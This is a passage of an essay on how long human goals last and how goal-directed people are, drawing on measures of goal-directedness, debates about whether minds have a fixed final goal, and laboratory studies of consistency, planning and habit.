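The result is zero because a fixed goal gives the same prediction every time. If the model gives medicine an 80 percent chance at each choice, it gains 2.35 nats on the first half and loses 4.58 on the second. Every percentage other than 50 loses more than it gains, so the model does best by treating all ten choices as coin tosses.

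This holds only if the goal treats every choice alike. If she had wanted to choose medicine exactly five times out of ten, and kept count, she would score about 1.40. That goal narrows the 1,024 possible sequences to the 252 with exactly five medical choices, and ln(1,024 ÷ 252) is about 1.40. No goal about the total can score higher, because the total is the same whether or not the medical choices come first.

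A goal that can change with the date gets the maximum score, but it would do so for anybody's choices. If she had tossed a coin ten times and obeyed it, we could afterwards write a schedule that matched every toss, such as medicine, music, music, medicine and so on. Cutting her life into shorter periods has the same effect, because a period with a single choice always yields 0.69 nats, whatever she chose.

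Fitting a goal to the record of behavior afterwards is as empty as saying that a bottle cap has the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. MacDermott and colleagues mention two remedies: considering only goals about outcomes, not actions, and penalizing complicated utility functions.

A simple penalty would be the logarithm of the number of goals we could pick from. With a free choice among all 1,024 schedules, the penalty is ln 1,024, or 6.93, which cancels the whole score. If we allow at most one change of goal, there are only 20 schedules, because the student can start with either goal and can switch after any of the first nine choices or never. The penalty falls to ln 20, or 3.00, and she keeps about 3.9 nats. So we can reasonably say that she had one goal and then another, as long as we don't add another goal whenever her choices don't fit.

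Lapses make a change of goal harder to detect. Suppose she had chosen medicine 80 percent of the time before the change and music 80 percent of the time after it. Each choice would add 0.19 nats, for a total of 1.9, which is less than the penalty of 3.0. She would have to make about twenty choices, ten before the change and ten after it, before "one goal and then another" did better than coin tossing. Someone who often lapses must therefore keep a goal longer before an observer has good reason to believe in it.

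Some goals depend on the date. A Muslim who skips lunch during Ramadan and eats it the following month might produce the same record as the student, with five choices one way and five the other. But anyone with a calendar could have predicted that change, while nobody, including the student herself, could have predicted hers. This suggests that we can measure optimization time in practice by inferring a goal from someone's early choices and checking how long it keeps predicting the later ones.

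An observer doesn't always have to wait for the final outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate state as toward the outcome. Whatever the student does today about qualifying has to work through tomorrow's state, including her notes, her marks and her bank balance, so she is at least as goal-directed toward that whole state as toward graduation. She may, however, be less goal-directed toward graduation. A week of hard study shows that she is after something, but the week might look the same if she were going to lose interest in medicine a month later.

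### Whether optimization takes time at all

Flint's definition requires optimization to take time, because a system that moves toward a target and recovers from disturbances needs a before and an after. But if the period a goal must last can shrink to one choice, optimization may not need any time. One of Flint's readers thought the time requirement was the biggest problem with the definition. In a mathematical optimization problem, the task is to find the value of x that makes some quantity largest or smallest, and the problem doesn't have to involve time. The reader thought it would be very surprising if time turned out to be essential to optimization.

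The reader's counterexample was a program that finds the answer in one step. To minimize (x − 3)², for example, a stepwise program would start with a guess and move it gradually toward 3. The one-step solver sets the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and gets x = 3. It has no intermediate guess, so nobody can overwrite one and watch the program recover. The reader also mentioned a system that tries many options in parallel and then selects the best.

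Flint found the one-step solver fascinating but asked why dependence on time should count against a definition. Someone else suggested that the solver does follow a path over time, because the computer running it passes through a series of physical states. The objector replied that Flint's definition requires the target states to be among the possible starting states, but the computer's starting states may not include any of its finished ones. We could get around this by counting a computer that already displays the answer as a possible starting state, though this seems artificial.

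Another commenter proposed distinguishing a maximizer, which finds the highest value by whatever method, from an optimizer, which takes an existing state and finds a better one. Under these definitions, a process that gets stuck at a low local maximum is still an optimizer, even though it is useless as a maximizer.

People both make choices in a single step and work toward outcomes over time. A woman comparing four loans may see at a glance which is cheapest, much as the one-step solver does, but she then has to make the payments for twenty years. An optimizer in the sense used here steers outcomes, and it has to keep steering until the outcome arrives.

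Sometimes a person can arrange for something more durable to pursue a goal for them. A grandmother might spend one afternoon setting up an irrevocable trust for a child's education. If she then forgot about it, turned against universities or died, the trustees would still pay the fees.

### The lifetime of a goal and the length of a project

If a person has a 5 percent chance of dropping a goal each year, the chance of keeping it for n years is 0.95ⁿ. The chance of still having the goal at the end of a project is 95 percent for a one-year project, about 60 percent for a ten-year project and about 36 percent for a twenty-year project. These figures leave out all other causes of failure.

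Whether a person's goals are stable enough for optimization depends on how long the project takes relative to how long the goal lasts. If someone has a 5 percent chance of dropping a goal each year, it lasts twenty years on average. Someone with an even chance of dropping any goal within a year would still have almost a 99 percent chance of keeping one for a week. This person would very likely keep a goal long enough to finish a chess tournament, but would be very unlikely to keep one long enough to finish a medical degree.

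The 5 percent in this calculation is invented, and measured rates of change come later. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because a student might be more inclined to quit in the first year than in the last. The formula also treats every departure as final, although people do return to abandoned goals, as the student did.

Still, it implies that people can get more out of a short-lived goal by working faster. If someone rich enough to hire a large staff finishes the twenty-year project in two years, the chance that the goal lasts long enough rises from 0.36 to 0.90. Their goals are no more stable than anyone else's, but more of them last long enough to have effects.

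### Means without a fixed end

So far the student has had one goal at a time, even if it didn't last. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, whose LessWrong question prompted the werewolf example, doubts that people have goals in quite this sense. He was writing about AI, and observed that many writers on the subject picture a capable mind as having a fixed final goal in its outermost loop. In this picture, the goal determines which abilities the mind uses and when, and nothing that happens inside the mind can change the goal.

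These writers often cite the rapid rise of humans over other apes as a precedent for how powerful a mind with a fixed outermost goal could become. But nostalgebraist pointed out that people don't seem to have such a goal. Their goals often change, and they often permit or even welcome this, whereas a mind built around a fixed goal would try to prevent it. He concluded that humans did not need a fixed outermost goal to become so capable.

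On his account, their abilities are general tools for many goals. The student can use the same talent for planning to draw up a revision timetable or to book a tour. She can reason from ends to means in all parts of her life without having a single end that governs them all.

In a later comment, nostalgebraist rejected the idea that she maximizes expected utility with a utility function that changes over time. He thinks people sometimes use decision-theoretic reasoning as a tool, but that no overall ranking of outcomes determines when they use it. As evidence, he said that people seek power less than a maximizer with their abilities would, and that those who do seek it often want it for its own sake. He worried that even saying "our goals change" might concede too much, since it implies that a person's goals play the role of a utility function.

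This is a strong argument against the idea that great ability requires one permanent goal. A permanent goal could still make a large difference, as the twenty-year project suggests. The argument also depends on people's goals really changing, and some apparent changes have other explanations.

### Changed goals, changed plans and changed beliefs

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while a subgoal, or instrumental goal, is something they want because it helps with something else. The student could have left medicine at twenty-one for at least three reasons. She might have come to believe that she would fail her exams. She might have wanted admiration all along, for example, and decided that music was a better way to get it. Or she might have stopped caring about whatever had made medicine attractive.

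One test would be to undo the other changes and see whether her old choice returns. If she would have gone back to her textbooks once convinced that she would certainly pass, then only her belief had changed. If she would have given up both careers for an easier route to admiration, then medicine and music were both subgoals. If she believed she would pass and still had every reason that first drew her to medicine, but those reasons no longer moved her, that would be good evidence that a final goal had changed. The test is imperfect because people are often unsure why they want things, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't show what someone wants.

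nostalgebraist gave five examples of people's goals changing. Some people who grew up eating meat come to feel concern for animals. People gain or lose a religion. Mathematicians devote their lives to a subject they had once never heard of. Parents report that their children matter to them in a way they couldn't have anticipated. He also said that he used to feel a strong need to discover the one true ethical theory, but gradually lost that need and became more moved by particular cases of harm.

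He admitted that several of these could be changes of belief. Someone who lives to serve God and then concludes that God does not exist may have lost a belief and, with it, any way to pursue the goal. A mathematician may always have loved hard puzzles and only later discovered where the best ones are. He also allowed that parenthood might be a special case, since natural selection obviously favors it. He thought the examples were hard to explain away together because they were so varied.

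The change in nostalgebraist himself looks most like a change in a final goal. He finds his younger self strange and a little silly, but can't produce a fully satisfying argument that his younger self was wrong. If new information had changed his mind, he could presumably say what it was. Parenthood is also awkward for the textbook view. According to nostalgebraist, some people who don't currently want children have them anyway because they expect their values to change and would like that to happen. A textbook agent judges its future by its present utility function, so it could do this only if that function already favoured acquiring the new values.

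The distinction also affects how we should measure optimization time, because goals at different levels can last for different periods. The student's goal of passing chemistry might have lasted six months and her goal of becoming a doctor three years, while a wish to be admired might have lasted all twelve years.

### What might stay fixed

One commenter replied to nostalgebraist that people do have a fixed outermost goal, which is homeostasis, or keeping conditions within the range in which a person is alive and healthy. People who are hungry look for food, people who lack salt crave it, and people who touch a hot stove pull their hand away. They also plan ahead for these needs by working for pay and finding somewhere to live. It would be hard to talk anyone out of pursuing this goal. The commenter added that something has to decide which subgoal a person pursues at any moment and how to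 trade it off against the others.

Others objected that people sometimes starve themselves to death or become martyrs for reasons they find compelling, so survival seems to compete with other aims on the same level rather than override them. The commenter conceded that some things can override homeostasis, but maintained that it withstands disturbance much better than most other pursuits. Someone else pointed out that homeostasis doesn't explain why people go on dates or to college, and the commenter agreed that it was only one major class of behaviour.

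Homeostasis is a goal that can last a lifetime, which is long enough, but it does not settle most of the choices that raised the question. If medicine and music would keep the student equally well fed and housed, the goal of staying alive gives her no reason to prefer either, and her MEG for that goal is zero over all ten choices.

Another reply is that goals do shift, but that this probably doesn't matter much. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, health, skills and friends, so a mind that keeps changing its goal will still pursue most of the same means. The student can spend her savings on either tuition or studio time, so if she suspects that she may change her mind, she has an extra reason to save. An observer who judged her by her bank balance might find her consistently goal-directed for all twelve years.

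When a person's goals change, how much of what she has accumulated remains useful depends on how specialized it is. If she leaves chemistry to join a band, she can still use her savings, but her chemistry certificate won't help her there. The idea that people accumulate generally useful resources as their goals change also fits poorly with nostalgebraist's observation that people don't seek power as much as a maximizer would. Even if she becomes rich, she will have gained resources useful for many goals without having steered toward any one of them.

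The commenter who made this point also argued that, to the extent that someone has large effects on the world, their actions must have added up by pointing in roughly the same direction, and so came closer to optimizing for something. This seems right for effects that require years of work, such as founding a hospital. It can't be right for all large effects, because someone who drops a cigarette in a dry forest can destroy a town in an afternoon without aiming at anything.

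Quintin Pope thinks that learning systems, including people, have something closer to a continuous distribution over possible values than a definite set of true goals that might or might not change. No single value in the distribution is the real one. Which values are active depends strongly on the situation, and the distribution itself shifts as the person meets new situations.

He also explained that people might welcome a change in their values because their existing ones can be of little help with an unfamiliar problem. Someone who has absorbed "don't steal", "don't kill" and "be nice", for example, will find little guidance in them for choosing a charity. They might try classical utilitarianism, the view that they should produce as much well-being as possible. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and killing, where they already have values they trust, so they look for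 cases in which it conflicts with those values. When they find one, they adjust the theory, restrict it to questions such as charity, or give it up. They may end up with rule utilitarianism, the view that they should follow the rules that tend to have the best results.

If Pope is right, we can measure both how long a goal stays active and how long the overall pattern of goals lasts. A surgeon may care most about precision at work and kindness at home, so her active goal changes twice a day while the overall pattern stays the same for decades. The student may have changed less than she seemed to at twenty-one. Perhaps she was always inclined to throw herself into whatever the people around her were doing, and she spent three years among medical students and the next few among musicians.

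A goal that depends on the situation leaves less room for cheating than one that depends on the date, because situations recur. If the surgeon is careful in one operation and kind at one dinner, we can check what she does at the next operation and the next dinner. We could also check whether a month on a hospital ward brought back the student's old habits. Pope didn't propose such tests, and he deliberately left open what a value is and how brains implement it, so his account is more a sketch than a theory with evidence behind it.

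MEG has a related weakness. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it can give very different scores to two almost identical ways of behaving if they differ in an early move that leads to different situations. For example, two students with nearly the same character could look very different after ten years because one answered an advertisement for a bassist.

### People who adopt one lasting aim

Some people seem to organize their lives around a single aim. Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, calls such an aim a life goal. He defines it as a terminal objective (his term for a final goal) toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset. Someone with this mindset tries to keep the objective from changing and cares about it everywhere, not only during working hours or within one role. They also look for more efficient ways to achieve it, which may include reshaping their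 own psychology.

Gloor says "successfully" because people can deceive themselves. Someone who talks constantly about helping the poor may be working to preserve their own belief that they care, while pursuing more ordinary needs.

Most ambitions are what he calls life plans, which people pursue without the optimizing mindset, usually to satisfy needs such as status or curiosity. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives at her hospital but never ask whether another job, or a donation to charity, would save more. The student's first attempt at medicine was a life plan. She worked hard for it but did nothing to make sure she would still want it at twenty-five.

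Life plans and life goals also feel different when they end. People can usually describe a changed life plan as a step in their development. Adopting a new life goal, however, is a failure by the standard of the old one, and giving up the old one is more likely to leave a break in someone's biography, so that they later say their past self feels like a different person.

This comes close to the fixed outermost goal that nostalgebraist says people lack. The two accounts are compatible, because Gloor thinks life goals are optional and not especially natural for people. He also thinks they depend on the same psychological mechanisms as everything else a person wants. Someone adopts an aim partly because it meets a need, then comes to identify with the aim more than with the need. The need remains, and in bad enough circumstances even the most dedicated people give up their life goals.

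Gloor bases much of this on introspection. When he decides between a weekend's skiing and a weekend at home, he imagines both and redescribes them until one feels right. If he chooses skiing, the weekend at home goes from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring". He thinks people choose careers and life goals in much the same way. Redescribing their options this way also helps them stick to a goal when it becomes unpleasant. He gives no data on how many people have life goals or how long they keep them.

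He also admits that the line between final and instrumental goals can be unclear here. He imagines a woman with agoraphobia, an intense fear of leaving safe places, who makes it her life goal to spend happy moments near her house. She sincerely treats this goal as final, but it looks very much like a way of coping with fear.

Life goals also differ in how much they depend on lasting to the end. Some are about outcomes, such as curing a disease. Others are about living up to a role, such as being a good parent. Gloor calls these trajectory-based goals, and his example is Achilles, who throws himself into every battle. If Achilles were maximizing his fame, he would first consider whether he was likely to survive long enough to win any. His behaviour makes more sense if he is trying to be the bravest warrior, who wouldn't stop to consider that.

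Suppose, as before, that a person has a 5 percent chance of giving up each year. If a twenty-year project has value only when it is complete, the chance of getting anything from it is 0.36. Someone trying to be a good parent with the same risk will complete about twelve of the twenty years on average, and each of those years does the child some good even if the parent later loses interest.

People with outcome-focused goals therefore have the most to gain from preventing changes in what they want. If precautions cut the annual risk of such a change from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that a goal lasts through a one-year project rises only from 0.95 to 0.99, but for a twenty-year project it rises from 0.36 to 0.82. These precautions work equally well for a goal that the person would be better off losing, and the woman who stays near her house could use them too.

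## Laboratory tests of choice and planning

Gloor bases his account of how people commit to goals mostly on observing his own choices. Economists and psychologists have tested thousands of people, usually in sessions of about an hour with small sums of money at stake. Some of their experiments test whether a person's choices fit a single utility function, and others test whether people plan ahead to reach a goal or just repeat what has worked before.

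### Whether one utility function fits

Nobody can observe a utility function, but some sets of choices rule one out. Suppose an experimenter asks the student to divide points between a blue account and a red account. A coin toss will decide which account pays, and she loses the points in the other. In the first round she can take up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or a mix in which each red point replaces two blue ones. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round the limits switch to 50 blue or 100 red, with each blue point replacing two red ones, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red.

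She spent her whole budget in both rounds. In the first round, the 40 blue and 20 red points she later chose would have used only 80 percent of it, 40 percent for each color. She could have had that mix with some budget left over, so she must have preferred the 20 blue and 40 red she chose. In the second round, 20 blue and 40 red would have used only 80 percent of her budget, and she turned that mix down. No utility function that ranks more points above fewer can account for both choices.

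The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind. If someone's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes one bundle at least as much as another, then the first must cost at least as much as the second whenever she picks the second. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of budget choices satisfies the axiom, some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. Conversely, if a utility function fits the choices of a person who always wants more, those choices satisfy the axiom. An experimenter can therefore test whether any utility function fits without guessing which one.

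Few people pass perfectly, so Afriat also devised a score, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion when working out which mixes the person turned down, and stop as soon as the contradictions disappear. The student's contradictions disappear at 80 percent, when each mix she rejected costs exactly the reduced budget, so she scores 0.8. She would have scored 1 if she had bought mostly the cheaper colour, with 80 blue and 10 red in the first round and 10 blue and 80 red in the second. Each of those mixes would have cost 170 percent of her budget in the other round, so she couldn't have afforded either one when she chose the other.

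Inconsistent choices can also cost money, through what economists call a money pump. A trader could buy 40 blue and 20 red at the first round's prices for 80 percent of a budget, then sell them to the student at the second round's prices for a full budget. If he also bought the other mix at the second round's prices and sold it to the student at the first round's, he would make 40 percent of a budget in all.

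Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 rounds like these to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. A computer drew the budget lines at random, and each person was paid their winnings from one random round, at four points to the euro. The average score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the contradictions. About 23 percent of people made no contradictory choices, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for counting someone as close enough to a utility maximizer.

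Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked a random point on every line, to see how easily chance alone could produce a high score. All of the simulated people violated the axiom, and their scores averaged 0.659. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 percent of the simulated ones.

| Group | Average efficiency score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.881 |
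| Aged 16 to 34 | 0.920 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.843 |
| Low education | 0.863 |
| High education | 0.899 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month | 0.856 |
| Household income of €5,000 a month or more | 0.901 |
| Simulated random choices | 0.659 |

Students and staff at Berkeley had done better in an earlier laboratory version, averaging 0.954 over 50 rounds. Scores also varied widely within every Dutch group. A tenth of people scored below 0.68, which is close to what random choice would produce.

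Among 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that a consistency score one standard deviation higher, for the person who handled the money, went with about 18 percent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education, age and occupation. Adding income from earlier years or leaving out education hardly changed the result. The link is less secure than this suggests, because it was weaker with another index Varian proposed, which adjusts each choice separately. The survey also could not show that consistency made households wealthier. Still, it is striking that a short task with coloured accounts predicts wealth at all, since wealth depends on a great many decisions over many years.

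People can choose badly and still get a perfect score. Someone who always puts everything in the blue account is perfectly consistent, because she maximizes blue points. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so she would do better to favour whichever colour is cheaper. Only 29 people almost always put everything in the same account, but many made milder versions of the mistake. Choi and colleagues measured this by adding the mirror image of each choice, with blue and red swapped, and scoring all 50 choices as if the same person had made them. Someone who cared only about the chances of winning money would pass this test too. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733 when the mirror images were included.

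A person can also get a perfect score without weighing outcomes. Someone who always splits the points equally between the accounts will pass, and may follow that rule only because it saves thought. Choi and colleagues point out that the preferences inferred from such a rule may not be the person's real ones. An efficiency score is therefore evidence about whether a person's choices are consistent with each other, and much weaker evidence that the person is searching for the best ones.

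### Prices that contradict choices

All the choices in the Dutch experiment had the same format. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, changed the format and found that people contradicted themselves. They used pairs of bets with similar average winnings, of which this pair is typical:

- **Safer bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
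- **Riskier bet:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

In one experiment, people compared two bets. The safer bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. The average payoffs were nearly equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people who choose to play the safer bet in such experiments still put a higher price on the riskier one. If the price is what a bet is worth to them, their choices and prices imply opposite preferences. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, so people start from $16 and don't lower their price enough to account for the odds.

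The economists Grether and Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) lists thirteen possible explanations for the psychologists' results, including that the subjects had too little reason to care or had guessed the purpose of the experiment. Grether and Plott designed their own experiments to rule out as many of these as they could. With real money at stake, people who chose the safer bet still priced the riskier one higher about 70 percent of the time. The opposite reversal was much rarer. Carelessness should cause reversals in both directions, so it can't be the whole explanation.

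The reversals are compatible with the Dutch results, because a person can be consistent across 25 budget lines and across 25 prices while using a different ranking for each. This matters for definitions that begin with a preference ranking, such as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power. If the student prefers the safer bet when she chooses and the riskier one when she sets prices, winning the riskier bet counts as more optimization under one ranking than under the other, even if she hasn't changed between the two questions.

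In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed students six products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, under rules that gave them a reason to be honest. Those with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one.

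In another experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to unpleasant noises lasting between 10 seconds and a minute. The researchers first asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. The 10-cent group then demanded about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. Each person seemed to pick up a starting price almost by accident and then adjust it sensibly for the length of the noise.

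The size of the effect is in doubt. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect of the first price. But the logical point holds even if the effect is small. GARP compares a person's choices with each other, so a test of consistency will miss any influence that shifts them all together. If a random number moves someone's starting price and she then adjusts it consistently, she can score 1 for consistency while pursuing preferences she didn't have before the experiment.

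### Whether people want to be consistent

One way to defend the utility function is to treat the contradictions as slips. If the student saw her two mixes side by side, she might agree that she had got one of them wrong. Her choices alone can't show whether she did, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave, but an experimenter who asks her to reconsider them gets some evidence of what she would call a mistake.

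In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked subjects which general rules for choosing between lotteries they wanted their own decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer. Under one such rule, independence, if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should also prefer a coin toss that gives you A on heads to one that gives you B on heads, as long as tails gives the same result in both. The subjects then chose between actual lotteries, some of which were designed to lead people to break these rules. When a choice broke a rule that the subject had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the subject change the choice, drop the rule or leave both alone. Many people changed their choices to fit the rule.

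People might endorse any rule that sounds official, so the list also included control rules that are not standard in the theory of choice. Sixty percent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects endorsed all six standard rules, and 64.5 percent endorsed none of the controls. On average, subjects endorsed about five of the six standard rules and fewer than one of the controls. Those who understood the material better were also more likely to endorse the independence rule and less likely to endorse its control counterpart.

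Earlier work had suggested the opposite. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for and against a rule they had broken, and most of them went on breaking it. Many researchers concluded that such choices reflect real preferences that the theory fails to capture. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the concern that the newer experiments, too, all involve some "education" or "preaching". In Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, people meet the rules in abstract form before they see any lotteries. A rule can appeal to someone in the abstract but much less once she sees what she would have to give up. Humphrey and Kruse skip this step and confront people directly with what they chose.

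People may also see breaking some rules of choice as a mistake, but not others. Varaine has reproduced Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis and replicated the experiment to examine these differences. Someone might be embarrassed that her preferences run in a circle, but not regret paying extra for a sure thing, which can violate independence. She would then want a consistent ranking without wanting to maximize expected utility in the textbook sense.

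A person can want to be consistent without having been guided by a utility function all along. When she revises her choices, she may be uncovering a ranking she already had, or making one up on the spot because somebody has shown her that she lacks it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results fit both descriptions. If the second is right, consistency would be something people can work toward when they notice a conflict, and in ordinary life they rarely notice one.

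### Looking two steps ahead

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search through possible actions as well as have a ranking. Psychologists usually test for such a search by separating two ways of learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever has led to reward, while a model-based learner works out what to do next from an internal map of where each action leads.

It is surprisingly hard to tell these apart from outside, because both will usually go back to an action that paid off. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which they sometimes disagree. Each trial has two steps:

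1. The player chooses between two symbols, which we can call left and right. Left usually leads to a pink screen (70 percent of the time) and otherwise to a blue one. Right usually leads to blue and otherwise to pink.
2. The screen shows two more symbols. The player chooses one, and it either pays money or doesn't. The chances of payment drift slowly, so there is always something new to learn.

Trials with a rare transition can distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the player chooses left, lands unexpectedly on blue and wins. A model-free learner will be more likely to choose left again, because left ended in a win. A model-based learner will be more likely to choose right, because the win makes blue more attractive and right is the better way to get there.

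Suppose, for example, that before this win the player thought the best symbol on each screen won half the time, and that the win raises her estimate for blue to 60 percent. Choosing left now gives her a 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 53 percent chance of winning, while choosing right gives her 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 57 percent. She should therefore switch to right, even though she just won after choosing left.

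Seventeen people played 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both model-based and model-free learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was smaller after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixed the two kinds of learning, and the median person's mix was 39 percent model-based and 61 percent model-free. People varied a good deal. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17, and the effect that indicates planning was positive in 10. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had linked to model-free learning alone, reflected both kinds of prediction in about the same proportions as each person's choices did.

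For several years, researchers commonly took results like these to mean that everyone uses a mix of planning and habit to make choices. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparent habit was confusion about the task. They reached this view by accident. Their account of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, describes a version of the task in which rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice. Neither planning nor habit could explain this, and they concluded that the players had misunderstood the task.

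Feher da Silva and Hare replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story that explained why rare transitions happened. Their early poster (2018) describes a magic carpet version with 21 people and a spaceship version with 24. They expected the story to reduce confusion, but they did not expect the signs of model-free learning to vanish. On average, the players now behaved much like pure planners.

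A player who plans can seem to act from habit if she misunderstands the task. Suppose she thinks an unexpected blue screen means the routes have swapped, so that left now leads to blue. After a win on blue, she will choose left again to get back there. She is planning, but the standard analysis will count her choice as a repetition of what worked. Hare and Feher da Silva used simulations to show that mistakes like this can make someone who only plans appear to mix planning with habit, and they found evidence in older data that many people did misunderstand the task.

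This is a convincing explanation of the small groups they tested, though it may not cover everyone. They think people form a wide variety of models, which a simple split between model-free and model-based learning cannot describe. They don't claim that people always plan. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, other researchers had found that the payoffs in the original task gave players no incentive to be model-based, and a later version rewarded planning more. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that the demands of the environment guide how people divide control between the two strategies. If so, a low planning score may sometimes reflect a sensible decision not to plan.

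### Planning deeper

A medical degree, or even a decent game of chess, requires looking more than two steps ahead. The number of possible positions in chess makes it hard to model what a player is considering, so van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

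The researchers wrote a program that plays roughly as they think people do. It evaluates a position by its features, such as three pieces in line with an open fourth square. It searches possible replies, extends the most promising lines of play and drops the poor ones. It occasionally misses a feature. The researchers adjusted the program to predict a particular player's moves as well as possible, which let them estimate how many moves ahead that player was looking. More experienced players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app. They also remembered and reconstructed positions more accurately.

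Planning depth in this work is a property of the program that best imitates a player, whose thoughts were not observed directly. A strong player might sometimes recognize a pattern that a weaker one would need to search three moves ahead to find. But the program also included pattern recognition, and adding search still improved its predictions. This is better evidence of internal search than most critics of the word "optimizer" allow for, and it supports the commenter who thought people search explicitly when a problem calls for it.

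The program also partly supports the other side of that argument, because it drops most moves early, much as the critic said that brains do. And in this game, as in the two-step task, the rules define what counts as winning. A player can be excellent at searching for winning moves without having an objective that guides what she does after the game.

### Actions that outlive their purpose

The student in an earlier section might go to the library every evening because she wants to be a doctor, or because she always goes there. Outcome devaluation experiments are designed to tell such cases apart. An experimenter trains an animal or person to do something for a reward, makes the reward worthless to them, and then watches whether they keep doing it. The experimenter gives no rewards during this final test, so the subject can't learn from them that the action is no longer worthwhile.

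In the original studies, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then let them eat as many pellets as they liked, or paired the pellets with nausea. Rats with moderate training then pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food. Rats with long training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, so by this definition their behaviour had become a habit.

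Everyone knows that people have habits, so it should be easy to produce the same change in a person. Before 2018 only one published study, by Tricomi and colleagues, had managed it with longer training, in a sample of 31. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to do it, two of which copied Tricomi's procedure closely:

| Reward, and how it lost its value | People | Short training | Long training |
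|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock; experimenters disconnected one electrode | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| Avoiding a loud noise; experimenters removed one earpiece | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| Coins; a "stock market crash" made some worthless | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| M&Ms or Fritos; people ate their fill of one | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
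| M&Ms or popcorn; people ate their fill of one | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

All five experiments failed. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74 percent and to the dangerous one by 2 percent, and extra training made no reliable difference. In the noise experiment, people with a moderate amount of practice seemed slightly less flexible than beginners, but people with twice as much practice did not. After more than 11,000 presses, people still pressed less for the snack they were sick of. They did report that pressing had become more automatic in one respect, agreeing more often that they did it without having to remember to.

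These experiments don't establish that people act for the sake of outcomes and rats don't. Some pressing for unwanted rewards remained in every experiment, and de Wit and colleagues accept that this could be habit. They also suggest that longer training might have made the pressing habitual. Most of their tasks let people choose between two responses, and giving rats such a choice can keep them goal-directed even after long training. Tricomi's subjects lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think. In the two replications, people heard every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, whereas in Tricomi's original experiment they heard it only on the first day.

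Later results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game that people played in their daily lives. With longer training, they became less sensitive to a loss in the reward's value, as the rats had. However, more engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward. Habitual responding should continue under these conditions too, but the test did not detect habit induction.

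The test is also hard to interpret because someone may keep pressing for a worthless reward from either strong habit or weak planning. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, persist more than other people in avoiding a shock that has been disconnected. De Wit and colleagues think this is probably a problem with planning. In an earlier brain-imaging study, patients had unusual activity in the caudate, an area linked to goal-directed action, but no difference in the areas linked to habit. The two-step task doesn't resolve this, because its model-free score doesn't behave like a measure of habit. Two studies that de Wit and colleagues discuss found no relation between the score and persistence after devaluation, and in the app study, model-free learners were more goal-directed.

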